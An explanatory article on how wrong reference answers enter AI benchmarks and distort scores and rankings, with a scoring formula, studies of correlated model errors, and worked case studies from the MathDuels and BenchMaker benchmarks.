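# Wrong reference answers in AI benchmarks: how they arise, how they are found and what they do to scores

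## What a reference answer is, and how a wrong one changes a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to measure what a model can do. Each problem is stored with a reference answer, and a response earns a mark if it matches. Papers also call this the gold answer, the ground truth or the answer key. The score is the share of responses that match, so it reliably measures correctness only where the reference answers are correct. Many well-known benchmarks contain some wrong ones. People who write exams have always made mistakes, and language models now write test problems too, often with the solutions, so their mistakes also end up in the key.

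### From a problem to a score

The author, a person or a model, writes the problem and its reference answer. The solver, the model under test, attempts the problem without seeing that answer. A grader, which is a simple program or another language model, then decides whether the response matches the reference. For example, the problem might be "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20?", with 210 as its reference answer. However much working the solver shows, the grader compares only the final answer with 210 and records a one if they match or a zero if they don't. Measured accuracy is the share of ones over the whole set.

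How the grader compares answers depends on the kind of problem. On a multiple-choice test, it compares letters. For a formula, it must check whether two expressions are equal. For a programming problem, it runs the solver's code on test inputs and compares the outputs with stored ones, so the stored outputs are the reference answer.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual grading rule for the six physics benchmarks it examines, which accepts any derivation as long as the final answer is correct in some equivalent mathematical form. But the grader does not normally solve the problem itself. It compares the response with a stored answer, and if the two differ, the solver loses the mark even if the stored answer is the wrong one.

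### Four faults behind a lost mark

A solver can lose a mark through its own mistake or through a fault in the benchmark. Suppose the problem is to find the average speed of a train that covers 150 kilometres in two and a half hours. The answer is 60 kilometres per hour. If the author stored 55 as the reference answer, every solver that calculates correctly loses the mark.

An ill-posed problem has no answer, has several defensible ones, or lacks an assumption that the solver needs. This one has several: "A shop sells pens in packs of four and packs of six. Mara buys five packs. How many pens does she have?" Any even number from 20 to 30 fits, so a stored answer of 24 is a guess at what the author meant. The problem needs another sentence or has to be removed, because changing the stored answer would not help.

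Other problems are clear but have more than one right answer. "Give a prime number between 20 and 30" allows 23 and 29. If the benchmark stores only 23, a solver that gives 29 loses the mark. Storing both answers fixes this.

Finally, the grader may reject a correct response. For example, a solver asked for three quarters of 2 may write 1.5 when the stored answer is 3/2. A program that compares the two as strings of characters would find no match. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a grader that would not accept "15.0" for "15". In PHYBench, a set of physics problems, Ansari and colleagues found that the answer P/(3√6) for a rope tension was given a score of zero, although it equals the stored answer, √6P/18.

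Researchers classify these faults slightly differently. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a paper on automatic grading, sorts disputed cases into true grading errors, ambiguous or underspecified references, multiple valid answers and probable errors in the reference, which is close to the division above. Ansari and colleagues use three categories. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound problem, a grader error is a correct answer that the grader rejects, and a benchmark error is any defect in the problem or its reference answer.

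They applied these categories to 250 questions from four benchmarks on which the original graders had rejected the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The model had failed up to five attempts at each question on two of the benchmarks and a single attempt on the other two. Physics doctoral students reviewed the questions and attributed 143 of the failures to benchmark errors, 95 to grader errors and 12 to the model. These proportions describe the failures of a very strong model, not the quality of the benchmarks as a whole. Even so, the 143 defective questions make up 28% of the 502 that the model attempted, and nobody reviewed the 252 that it passed.

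The sorting is uncertain. Two reviewers categorized 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, which a third review then resolved. In 34 of the 56, one reviewer had blamed the benchmark and the other had blamed the grader. They disagreed far less often about whether the model was at fault, which is what matters for its score.

### How a reference answer goes wrong

The simplest cause is a calculation error. In Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written problems, one physics question about the apparent angles between stars asks for a ratio of the form (1 − cos θ₁)/(1 − cos θ₂). The stored answer is −√2, but the correct answer is 2 − √2. According to the reviewer for Ansari and colleagues, the question's author had the right algebraic expression but got the last step of arithmetic wrong. Checking the sign would have caught the mistake, because no cosine exceeds 1 and the ratio therefore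 cannot be negative.

Errors of reasoning are harder to see because the working can look complete. A question in UGPhysics, an undergraduate set, asks whether a damped particle can ever return to its equilibrium position sooner when the resistance is below a critical value. The stored answer is "No". At the critical value the particle settles fastest without overshooting, but with less resistance it can reach the equilibrium position earlier and then swing past. The reviewer added that the author perhaps meant "without overshoot" and left it out. In that case the reasoning was fine and the problem is missing a condition, but it is hard to tell from the stored item alone.

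An author may also misremember a fact and store Sydney as the capital of Australia. Even when the author knows the right answer, an error can arise as the question or answer is copied into the dataset. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), a study of a widely used multiple-choice test, describes questions whose source gives B as the answer while the dataset stores C. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found that scanning software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as the one for three, which changes the question that the stored answer is attached to.

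When a program computes the reference answers, one bug can make many of them wrong. RuleArena Tax is a benchmark in which models apply tax rules to invented taxpayers. The program that generated its reference answers left out an instruction that an amount could not fall below zero. When *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) added only this instruction, the reference answers changed for 27 of 300 problems.

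A reference answer can also be right when the author writes it but wrong by the time of release because someone has since edited the problem. If the train in the earlier example now covers 180 kilometres, its speed is no longer 60 kilometres per hour. Authors who test their questions against current models as they write have a continuing reason to make such edits. Many contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a question set from a workshop, revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing the models' replies. Several did not notice that their original answer was wrong until they had to write out the solution.

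Once a wrong answer is in a published set, it tends to stay there and spread. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced some of the errors in seven benchmarks to older datasets whose questions and labels the builders had copied. They traced others to mechanical rules for assigning labels. In some sets that ask which of two responses is better, the builders inserted a mistake into one response and marked the other as better, even when it was so terse that a reader could reasonably prefer the flawed one.

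A language model that writes both problem and solution is exposed to all of these causes, because it calculates, reasons, recalls facts, carries values from one part of its output to another, often writes the code that computes the answer, and may rewrite the question to make it harder. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, point out that errors can enter at the question, the worked reasoning, the answer options or the stored answer, and they have their generating model check each step before continuing. When problem and solution have the same author, a single misunderstanding can also shape both, so that they agree and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

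### A formula for the measured score

The effect of wrong references on a score depends on three quantities. Let e be the reference error rate, the share of problems whose reference answer is wrong. Let A be the solver's accuracy on problems with correct references. Let s be the chance that, when the reference is wrong, the solver gives the same wrong answer.

Now pick a problem at random and assume a faultless grader. With probability 1 − e the reference is correct, and the solver earns the mark with probability A. With probability e the reference is wrong, and the solver earns the mark only by matching the mistake, which happens with probability s. Measured accuracy M is the sum of the two:

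M = (1 − e)A + e·s

Ill-posed problems fit the same formula if e includes them and s stands for the chance of hitting on whatever answer the benchmark stores.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 problems, 50 of them with wrong references (e = 5%), and a solver with A = 98% never repeats the author's mistakes (s = 0). The solver answers 931 of the 950 sound problems correctly and gets 19 wrong. It also loses all 50 marks on the other problems, so it scores 93.1%. Of its 69 recorded failures, 50 (about 72%) are errors in the key, so anyone who reads the failures to learn what the model cannot do will mostly be reading the author's mistakes. A second solver with A = 95% and s = 0 scores 90.25%.

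Suppose instead that the second solver shares many of the author's misconceptions and has s = 0.6. It is then marked correct on 30 of the 50 faulty problems, which raises its score by three points to 93.25%, above the better model's score.

### How often solvers repeat the author's mistake

A value of 0.6 for s is plausible because models tend to make the same mistakes as one another. If solvers made their mistakes at random, s would be close to zero on problems with open numerical answers, since there are so many ways to be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this correlation on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models on HELM, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard,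 the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. On questions of Colombian law, models that fail a question pick the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

These rates apply only when both models are wrong. If the author is a model, s is therefore the agreement rate multiplied by the chance that the solver also gets the problem wrong. If the agreement rate is 60% and the solver errs on half of the problems the author got wrong, s is 0.3. For s to reach 0.6, the solver would have to fail nearly all of those problems or be more closely related to the author. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the problems they both got wrong, and that agreement was generally higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

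The labeller and the solver are most closely related when they are the same model. A model that labels a test and then takes it repeats its own mistakes and gets credit for them, an effect *Silencer* (2025) calls wrong label bias. A solver may also learn a benchmark's errors in training. Land and Bikel counted how often each model agreed with the wrong label on items they had flagged as mislabelled, which estimates s directly. One reward model, a type of model that rates other models' responses, agreed 78% of the time, while its peers agreed 38% of the time. Land and Bikel suggest that it had either seen overlapping data or been tuned too closely to the benchmark. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a difference of that size adds two points to a model's score.

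Shared mistakes can even raise a score above the solver's true accuracy. Let r be the chance that the solver gives the right answer on a problem whose reference is wrong. Its true accuracy over the whole set is (1 − e)A + e·r, and the measured score differs from this by e(s − r). The score is therefore too high when the solver repeats the wrong reference answer more often than it gives the right one, and too low when the reverse is true. Kim and colleagues observed both effects when they used one model's answers as the key for the others. Models weaker than the one that supplied the key scored above their true accuracy, and stronger models scored below it.

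The same correlation limits how much a majority vote among models can tell us about a doubtful reference answer. In the Colombian study, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

### When rankings survive

For two solvers facing the same references, subtracting one score from the other gives

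M₁ − M₂ = (1 − e)(A₁ − A₂) + e(s₁ − s₂)

If both models match wrong references equally often, the last term is zero, so the gap between their scores is multiplied by 1 − e and their order stays the same. Yuan and colleagues reach the same result by solving for true accuracy, and conclude that faulty items don't change the ranking of two models as long as both score the same on them. This condition was known to be important well before language models. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) calculated how many imperfectly labelled samples are worth one perfectly labelled sample by assuming that the labeller and the classifier err independently. Without that assumption, they derived upper and lower bounds on the true error rate.

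The weaker solver scores higher when its advantage in s exceeds (1 − e)/e times its deficit in A. At an error rate of 5% the multiplier is 19, so a deficit of three points needs an advantage of more than 0.57, and the 0.6 in the example above was just enough. At 20% the multiplier is 4, so the same deficit needs an advantage of more than 0.12. Since s lies between zero and one, shared error cannot reverse the order when the deficit in A is e/(1 − e) or more. That limit is about one point at an error rate of 1%, a little over five points at 5% and 25 points at 20%.

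Tests with two possible answers are especially vulnerable to wrong reference answers, because when the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers incorrectly always matches it. POPE, for example, asks whether a given object appears in a picture. After relabelling its images and removing the ambiguous ones, *RePOPE* (2025) found that some models with the best scores on the original labels dropped to the bottom of the ranking.

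A high error rate does not always change scores or rankings much. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined part of ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition benchmark, and found that 32% of the pictures in that part had no correct label among the accepted answers. Scoring against corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only one point, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places in the ranking. This can happen if, on the mislabeled pictures, models match the wrong labels about as often as they match the corrected ones.

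Grader errors can also change how models rank. If a grader rejects a share g of a solver's correct responses, accuracy on sound problems falls from A to (1 − g)A, and g depends on how the model writes its formulas. On PHYBench, where grader errors outnumbered defective problems by three to one, Ansari and colleagues first measured 46.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 26.5% for GPT-5.6-Sol. After regrading and the removal of 13 defective questions, Gemini's 20-point lead disappeared, and the scores were 89.9% and 90.2%. The new order is weak evidence that GPT-5.6-Sol is better, because the difference is tiny and the reviewers had looked for defects only among that model's failures.

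### Why the harm is greatest near the ceiling

The number of marks that a solver loses to wrong references does not shrink as it improves. Its own mistakes do, so errors in the key take up a growing share of what remains. With an error rate of 5% and s = 0:

| Accuracy on sound problems (A) | Measured accuracy (M) | Share of recorded failures due to the key |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 12% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 21% |
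| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 51% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 72% |

Scores are also closer together among the top models, so less shared error is needed to reverse their order. At the same error rate, two solvers at 99% and 98% swap ranks if the weaker one's s is more than 0.19 higher. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the development set is faulty in BIRD, a benchmark for turning plain-language questions into database queries. It calculates that systems less than 5.09 points apart on BIRD are statistically indistinguishable, and that the leading system cannot be reliably separated from the next 20.

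A solver that never gives the same wrong answers as the key can score at most 1 − e, where e is the share of reference answers that are wrong. If a model scores higher, say 97% on a set with 5% wrong references, it must be giving some of the key's wrong answers. This ceiling can be far below 100%, and a difficulty filter, which keeps only problems that chosen models fail, lowers it further because models also fail problems with wrong reference answers. Among the ImageNet pictures that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

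## MathDuels: models write problems for each other and a verifier settles disputes

In MathDuels, a mathematics benchmark that Xu and colleagues released in April 2026, language models write all the problems and reference answers. Each model also solves the problems the others wrote. A model can't be relied on to catch its own misunderstandings, so the other contestants do much of the checking. If any solver disagrees with a problem's author, another model examines the problem and can remove it or replace the author's answer.

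### How a problem gets its reference answer

Each of the 19 participating models wrote 30 problems, spread evenly over six areas: analysis, algebra, geometry and topology, discrete mathematics, probability and statistics, and applied mathematics. A model writes each problem in three stages. It first writes a prompt asking for a difficult problem in the given area. It then follows that prompt to write the problem and a single-value answer, which is easy to compare with other answers. Finally, it rewrites the problem to make it harder. This last stage can introduce a wrong reference answer, because the model may change the question and keep an answer that no longer fits.

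The other 18 models then attempt the problem. If they all agree with the author, the author's answer becomes the reference answer without further checking. If any model gives a different answer, the problem and the answers from the author and solvers go to a verifier, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting. If the verifier judges the problem ill-posed, it drops the problem. Otherwise it picks the submitted answer it considers correct, which becomes the reference answer even if it is not the author's.

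The models wrote 570 problems. The verifier dropped 11, about 2%, which left 559 problems with 18 attempts each, or 10,062 results.

On an ordinary benchmark, a wrong reference answer goes unnoticed unless a person later reads the answers marked wrong. In MathDuels, a disagreement between a solver and the problem's author triggers a check before anyone is scored. The check adds little work, since the solvers have to attempt the problems anyway.

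### Ratings, and the reward for a wrong answer

MathDuels rates its solvers with a Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory. The model gives each solver an ability θ and each problem a difficulty β, and assumes that

P(the solver answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

A solver whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. Fitting the model means choosing the abilities and difficulties that best explain the table of right and wrong answers. Solving a hard problem therefore counts for more than solving an easy one.

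A model's authoring rating comes from the difficulty of the problems it wrote. The overall rating on the leaderboard is the average of the solving and authoring ratings. GPT-5.4 at its high setting is the best solver, with 2268 points to 2214 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leads overall, by 1919 to 1870, because it wrote harder problems. xAI's Grok 4.20 solves about as well as the middle of the field but has the lowest authoring rating.

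This scheme would reward authors for wrong reference answers if nobody corrected them. When the reference answer is wrong, solvers that get the problem right are marked wrong, so the Rasch model rates the problem as very hard and its author as very skilled. In MathDuels, the verifier can replace the answer, which lowers the estimated difficulty, and a cap stops an author from gaining credit for a hard problem that it answered wrongly itself. *SAGE*, a method for training models on problems they set each other, is stricter. The problem-setter earns a reward only if its own answer is right and its opponent fails.

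The cap fails if the verifier upholds a wrong reference, because the author then keeps the full benefit. If the verifier instead replaces a correct reference with a wrong one, an author that solved its own difficult problem loses credit it deserved.

A surviving error affects authors much more than solvers. Each solver attempts about 530 problems, so one wrong reference answer lowers its accuracy by at most a fifth of a percentage point, but the same problem is one of only 30 that determine the author's rating.

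### A count of subsets: 199 or 98

Kimi-K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote a counting problem and got the answer wrong. The problem asks how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Kimi gave 199, but the correct answer is 98.

The problem is easier to see with the 12 numbers placed around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Numbers that differ by 1 or 11 are neighbours, and numbers that differ by 2 or 10 are two steps apart. The condition therefore means that any two chosen numbers must be at least three steps apart.

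The subsets can now be counted by size. There is one empty subset and 12 with a single member. Twelve points form 66 pairs. Each point has four others that are too close, two on either side, which rules out 12 × 4 / 2 = 24 pairs and leaves 42.

Three chosen points split the other nine into three gaps of at least two points each. Six points fill the gaps to this minimum, and the remaining three can be distributed among the gaps in 10 ways. Going round the circle from one chosen point, there are 12 possible starting points and therefore 120 arrangements. Each subset is counted three times, once for each member that could be the start, so there are 40 subsets.

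Four points must be exactly three steps apart, and only three subsets satisfy this: {1, 4, 7, 10}, {2, 5, 8, 11} and {3, 6, 9, 12}. Five points would need a circle of at least 15. The total is

1 + 12 + 42 + 40 + 3 = 98

Entry A001609 in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives the same number, 98, for a ring of 12 sites. The sequence counts the ways to place molecules three sites wide on a ring without overlap. Each chosen number, together with the two empty places after it, corresponds to one molecule.

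Kimi's mistake may have come from a simpler problem in which only immediate neighbours are forbidden. According to MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, Lucas numbers count the subsets of points on a circle in which no two are neighbours. OEIS's *A000204* lists 199 as the eleventh Lucas number, so 199 would be the right answer to the simpler problem for 11 points. This explanation is a guess, and the match could be a coincidence.

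Xu and colleagues report that 16 of 19 models solved the corrected problem, and Kimi was presumably one of the three that failed. If all the models were equally able, that pass rate would put the problem's difficulty 1.7 units below their ability. If the author's miscount of 199 had stayed in the key, at most three models would have matched it. The estimated difficulty would then have been at least 1.7 units above their ability, which would have placed this easy problem among the hardest in the set.

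### An operator norm: 2/√(5π) or 1/π

The second wrong reference is from DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its problem concerns the Volterra operator V, which turns a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 into its running integral:

Vf(x) = ∫₀ˣ f(t) dt

The size of a function, written ‖f‖, is the square root of the integral of |f|² over the interval. The norm of V is the largest factor by which V can multiply the size of a function. DeepSeek's problem was to find this factor for functions whose integral over the interval is zero. Its answer was 2/√(5π), about 0.505, but the correct value is 1/π, about 0.318.

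To find it, we set u = Vf. Then u′ = f almost everywhere, and u(0) = 0 because the running integral starts at 0. Since the total integral of f is zero, u(1) = 0 as well. We now need to find how large u can be compared with its derivative if u is zero at both ends.

A function that vanishes at both ends can be written as a sum of sine waves, u(x) = b₁ sin(πx) + b₂ sin(2πx) + b₃ sin(3πx) and so on. Integrating the squares gives

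‖u‖² = ½ Σ |bₙ|²

‖u′‖² = ½ Σ n²π² |bₙ|²

Every term in the second sum is at least π² times the matching term in the first, because n is at least 1. Hence ‖u′‖² ≥ π²‖u‖², which is a form of the Poincaré inequality, and ‖u‖ is at most ‖f‖/π. The function f(x) = cos(πx) attains this bound because its integral over the interval is zero, its running integral is sin(πx)/π, and sine and cosine have the same norm there. The operator norm is therefore exactly 1/π.

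DeepSeek's answer, 0.505, was too high, but an obvious check would not have caught the error. Restricting the functions that V may act on cannot increase its norm, so the correct answer cannot exceed the norm of V without the restriction. *Norms of polynomials of the Volterra operator* (2022) quotes the mathematician Paul Halmos's result that the unrestricted norm is 2/π, about 0.637, and 0.505 is below that. Trying particular functions would not have helped either, because each trial only shows that the norm is at least some value, which cannot rule out an answer that is too high.

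But a rough upper bound rules it out. Because f integrates to zero, subtracting the constant x from the function integrated against f does not change the result. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives |u(x)|² ≤ x(1 − x)‖f‖². The integral of x(1 − x) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so the norm is at most 1/√6, or about 0.408.

Fifteen of the 17 models that Xu and colleagues count as solvers of this problem answered 1/π, and the verifier replaced DeepSeek's answer. DeepSeek's question was sound and had a standard solution. Xu and colleagues take the case as evidence that posing a coherent problem and solving it are separate abilities.

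### When most solvers are wrong

In both examples a large majority of solvers had the right answer, so a vote would have corrected the key. But voting fails on some of the hardest problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked how many different groups with 2024 elements have every element of odd order in the commutator subgroup. (A group is a set with an operation that behaves like the composition of symmetries, and the commutator subgroup measures how much the sequence of composition matters.) The reference answer is 15, and only 8 of 19 models are listed as solving the problem.

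The reference is nevertheless correct. Since 2024 = 8 × 11 × 23, the elements of odd order form a subgroup of 253 elements. The condition forces this subgroup to be cyclic, and some elements of the part of order 8 must reverse its component of order 11, and some must reverse its component of order 23. Counting the groups then comes down to counting the ways in which each group of order 8 can do this, treating two ways as the same if a relabelling of the group turns one into the other:

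| Group of order 8 | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| Cyclic group C₈ | 1 |
| C₄ × C₂ | 5 |
| C₂ × C₂ × C₂ | 2 |
| Symmetries of a square | 5 |
| Quaternion group | 2 |
| Total | 15 |

More than half the models disagreed with a correct answer, so disagreement cannot establish which answer is right, though it is still a good reason to recheck a problem. In MathDuels the verifier decides, and it can accept an answer that only a minority of models gave. The scheme therefore depends on wrong references producing disagreement and on the verifier resolving it correctly.

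### Wrong answers that everyone shares

The verifier checks a problem only when at least one solver's answer differs from the author's, so a mistake shared by the author and all 18 solvers is never checked. About 39% of the problems, or roughly 218 of the 559, were solved by every model. These include all the problems that never reached the verifier, and may include a few where the solvers all agreed and the verifier corrected the author.

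The remaining 61% produced at least one disagreement. With so many solvers, false alarms are common. If each of the 18 had a 98% chance of being right and made mistakes independently, at least one would go wrong on 30% of sound problems. But such a sensitive rule is very unlikely to miss an isolated mistake by the author. Even if each solver had a 60% chance of repeating the mistake, all 18 would do so only about once in 10,000 cases, again assuming independence.

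That calculation is far too optimistic for misconceptions that models share. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how often four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer. This happened on none of 530 mathematics problems but on 6 of 198 problems from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Three of the six were in chemistry and three in physics. In one, all four models made the same assumption about how to count the turns of an accelerating wheel and answered 2,500 revolutions where the key has 3,536. In another, they gave an energy per mole where the key has the same quantity per gram, which is arguably a problem with the question.

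The mathematics result, no cases in 530, is encouraging for MathDuels, though the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about three problems in a set of 559. Eighteen solvers should also be less likely than four to agree on a wrong answer. But the problems in MathDuels come from models that were trying to make them difficult, so the rate on existing mathematics tests may not carry over. An ill-posed problem can also go undetected if every model makes the same assumption about what is missing.

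The solvers are less varied than they appear, because the 19 entries include only 15 different models. Four models are entered twice, at high and low reasoning settings. The entries come from ten companies, with five from OpenAI and four from Google, and models from the same company share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also share more of their errors, so the overlap may grow as the contestants improve.

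In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and used compression to measure how similar the texts were. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. To correct for similarity that comes only from using the same characters equally often, they repeated the comparison with the characters scrambled and adjusted for the result.

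They then tested the models on ten benchmarks, including two of mathematics, GSM8K and AIME. For each pair of models, they took the attempts in which at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected the result for chance, so that zero means no more agreement than expected and one is the maximum. The pairs with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167, and those with the least similar averaged 0.086. When they sorted the pairs by similarity in meaning instead, the two averages were almost the same, at 0.141 and 0.139.

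The organisers of a contest like MathDuels could use such a measure to choose solvers that are more likely to expose each other's mistakes. Those solvers would still not be independent, since even the least similar pairs agreed more than they would by chance. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after adjusting for ability and similarity in meaning, though it was negative on all ten benchmarks.

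If every model makes the same mistake on a problem, the order of the solvers doesn't change, and the problem's author gains nothing because the problem looks easy. The mistake does harm later if someone reuses the problem in a fixed test or as training data and trusts the answer because 19 models agreed on it. It could also affect a new, stronger model that joins the contest and answers correctly, although that model's disagreement would send the problem to the verifier for the first time.

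### What the verifier can and cannot correct

The verifier chooses only among the answers contestants submitted. If no contestant found the correct answer, it cannot become the reference answer. This is most likely on the hardest problems, which also separate the best models.

Xu and colleagues print a wrong answer to a problem that they present as an example of strong authorship by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The problem asks for the largest number of open sets that a connected T₀ topology on 14 points can have if its longest chain contains three points. A topology on these points is a collection of subsets, called open sets, that includes the empty set, the whole set, and the union and intersection of any two of its members. The printed answer is 2¹⁰ + 2⁹ + 2⁸ + 1, or 1,793.

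An explicit example has more than three times as many. Call the points m, a, b and c₁ to c₁₁. Let the open sets be the whole set and every subset that leaves out m and contains b whenever it contains a. This collection meets the conditions:

- For any two points, some open set contains one and leaves out the other, which is what T₀ means.
- The only open set containing m is the whole set, so the points cannot be split into two separate open parts, and the topology is connected.
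- The longest chain consists of m, a and b.

There are 2¹¹ ways to choose among the c points and three ways to choose from a and b (neither, b alone or both). Adding the whole set gives 3 × 2¹¹ + 1 = 6,145 open sets.

The listed pass rate for this problem is 14 out of 19. It is unlikely that 14 models all arrived at 1,793, so the paper may have reproduced the problem or its answer incorrectly, and the benchmark may store the right value. If the benchmark does store 1,793, the verifier accepted a wrong reference answer after some of the solvers had disagreed with it.

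Even when the right answer is among the candidates, the other answers may influence the verifier. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked physics answers with and without a reference solution. On school and textbook questions, the official solution reduced GPT-5.2's average error from 13.1% of the available marks to 8.3%. When given a deliberately false solution, every model marked less accurately than it had with no solution. Some correct answers received almost no marks because they differed from the false solution.

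A verifier in MathDuels is given the author's answer, so it may favour that answer in the same way. The risk is probably smaller because the verifier is also given competing answers, whereas the physics markers had a single solution that they were supposed to treat as correct.

Models can also err in the opposite direction. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers given to model graders and found that the graders often ignored a replacement that contradicted their own answer. When the replacement agreed with their own answer, they graded almost as accurately as with the original. Ignoring the reference helps a verifier reject an author's wrong answer when its own is right, but also makes the verifier hard to correct when its own is wrong.

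*Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested a method in which a model answers a question itself before judging someone else's response. Judgments improved when the model's own answer was right but got worse when it was wrong, because the model used its wrong answer as the standard and penalised correct responses.

These findings matter in MathDuels because the verifier is also a contestant. GPT-5.4 at its high setting solves the problems of the other 18 entries, and its answer is one of the candidates when it acts as verifier. If it repeats a mistake it made as a solver, it marks its own wrong answer correct and the right answers wrong. It also judges disputes about the 30 problems it wrote and the 30 written by the same model at its low setting. It can repeat a mistake without favouring itself, because the same misunderstanding can lead it to the same answer in each role.

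### Replacing the verifier

Xu and colleagues verified 414 problems again with Gemini 3.1 Pro to test how much the results depended on the choice of verifier. Gemini and the original verifier model agreed on whether to keep or exclude 97.5% of the problems. When both kept a problem, they selected the same answer 99.4% of the time.

The 97.5% agreement on exclusions is weak evidence that the two verifiers exclude the same problems, because a verifier keeps nearly every problem. GPT-5.4 excluded about 2% of the full set, and two verifiers that each excluded 2% at random would still agree on about 96% of problems. Among the 414 problems, 97.5% agreement leaves roughly ten disputed exclusions, while a 2% exclusion rate would give each verifier only about eight exclusions. The two may therefore have excluded quite different problems as ill-posed.

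The agreement on answers is much stronger evidence, because two models choosing at random among several candidates would often differ. The two verifiers chose different answers on only two problems. Xu and colleagues worked through both by hand and found that each verifier had been wrong once. They then had each verifier make two more attempts and took the most common of its three choices, which corrected both errors.

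So these two errors were slips that the models did not usually make, and taking the most common of three answers removed them. Doing the same for every disputed problem would be a simple improvement over relying on one judgment, but it would not correct an error that a model makes consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with several of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both tended to be confident, with average confidence scores of about 0.85 and 0.78 out of 1. The sample is small. One comparison had 12 shared wrong answers, and the overlap there was not statistically significant. The result is still a reason to doubt that further attempts would expose mistakes that two verifiers share.

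The replay cannot reveal such mistakes either. If GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro select the same wrong answer, the comparison counts it as agreement. The hand checks covered only the two problems on which the models differed. Both models are also contestants and the two best solvers in the field. A person could get a better estimate of the verifier's accuracy by checking a random sample of its decisions, including some on which both models agreed.

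Still, the replay makes it unlikely that GPT-5.4 gained much from judging its own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose almost all the same answers, although it is GPT-5.4's closest rival and would not be expected to share a bias towards GPT-5.4's answers. Xu and colleagues conclude that the ranking would be essentially the same with either verifier. Statistical uncertainty already leaves each model with about five possible places out of 19 on average, so a few changed references would matter little.

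### How many of the authors' answers were wrong

Xu and colleagues do not report how many answers the verifier replaced. The two worked examples show that models sometimes write a sound problem and answer it wrongly, but not how often this happens. The verifier removed 11 problems for being ill-posed, but a problem with a wrong answer normally stays in the set once the answer has been corrected, so the 11 exclusions do not show how common wrong answers were.

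MathDuels reports "error rates" from 5.1% to 25.0%, which are the shares of solving attempts that failed. The paper doesn't report how often the reference answers were wrong. A model whose problems have an error rate of 25% may have answered all of them correctly and written problems that other models find hard.

A count of replaced answers for each author could separate these cases. The rates for individual models would be rough, because each wrote only 30 problems and one wrong answer is 3.3% of them. The rate across all 570 problems would be a useful estimate of how often current models give wrong answers to their own mathematics problems, at least when another model notices.

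## BenchMaker and verifier-backed generation: checks built into the writing of problems

MathDuels checks problems only after they have been written. Other systems check each problem while a model is still writing it, and repair or discard faulty ones before any tested model sees them. BenchMaker, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with a single model. It takes a description of the ability to be tested, which can be as short as "Number Theory", and produces a multiple-choice test.

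### How BenchMaker writes a question

The generating model, by default OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini, first expands the description into a fuller account of the task. For each question it receives some randomly chosen attributes to keep the questions varied. It then writes the question, a worked solution, the answer options and the letter of the correct option. It produces five candidates at a time and keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from the example questions in its prompt.

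Two checks protect the reference answer. In the first, the model reviews each part as it writes and starts again if it finds a mistake. In the second, it answers its own question several times and takes the most common answer. If this differs from the reference answer, the model compares the two worked solutions and decides which to keep. Yuan and colleagues chose a comparison because earlier research had found that models judge answers more accurately in pairs than one at a time.

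The second check relies on solver disagreement, as MathDuels does, but one model writes, solves and verifies the problems. If it repeats its original mistake in most of its attempts, the check finds no disagreement and the wrong answer stays.

The repeated attempts also provide a difficulty label: the share of attempts that differ from the reference answer. BenchMaker shows the model the hardest questions so far and asks for a harder one. But if the comparison misses a wrong reference answer, the model's correct answers count as failures, so the question looks hard and may become an example for later questions.

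### What faithfulness measures

Yuan and colleagues call a question faithful if it is well defined and its reference answer is correct. To measure this, they had another model, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, read each question and solution. It gave 0 if the final answer was wrong, 0.5 if the answer was right but the reasoning contained mistakes, and 1 if both were right.

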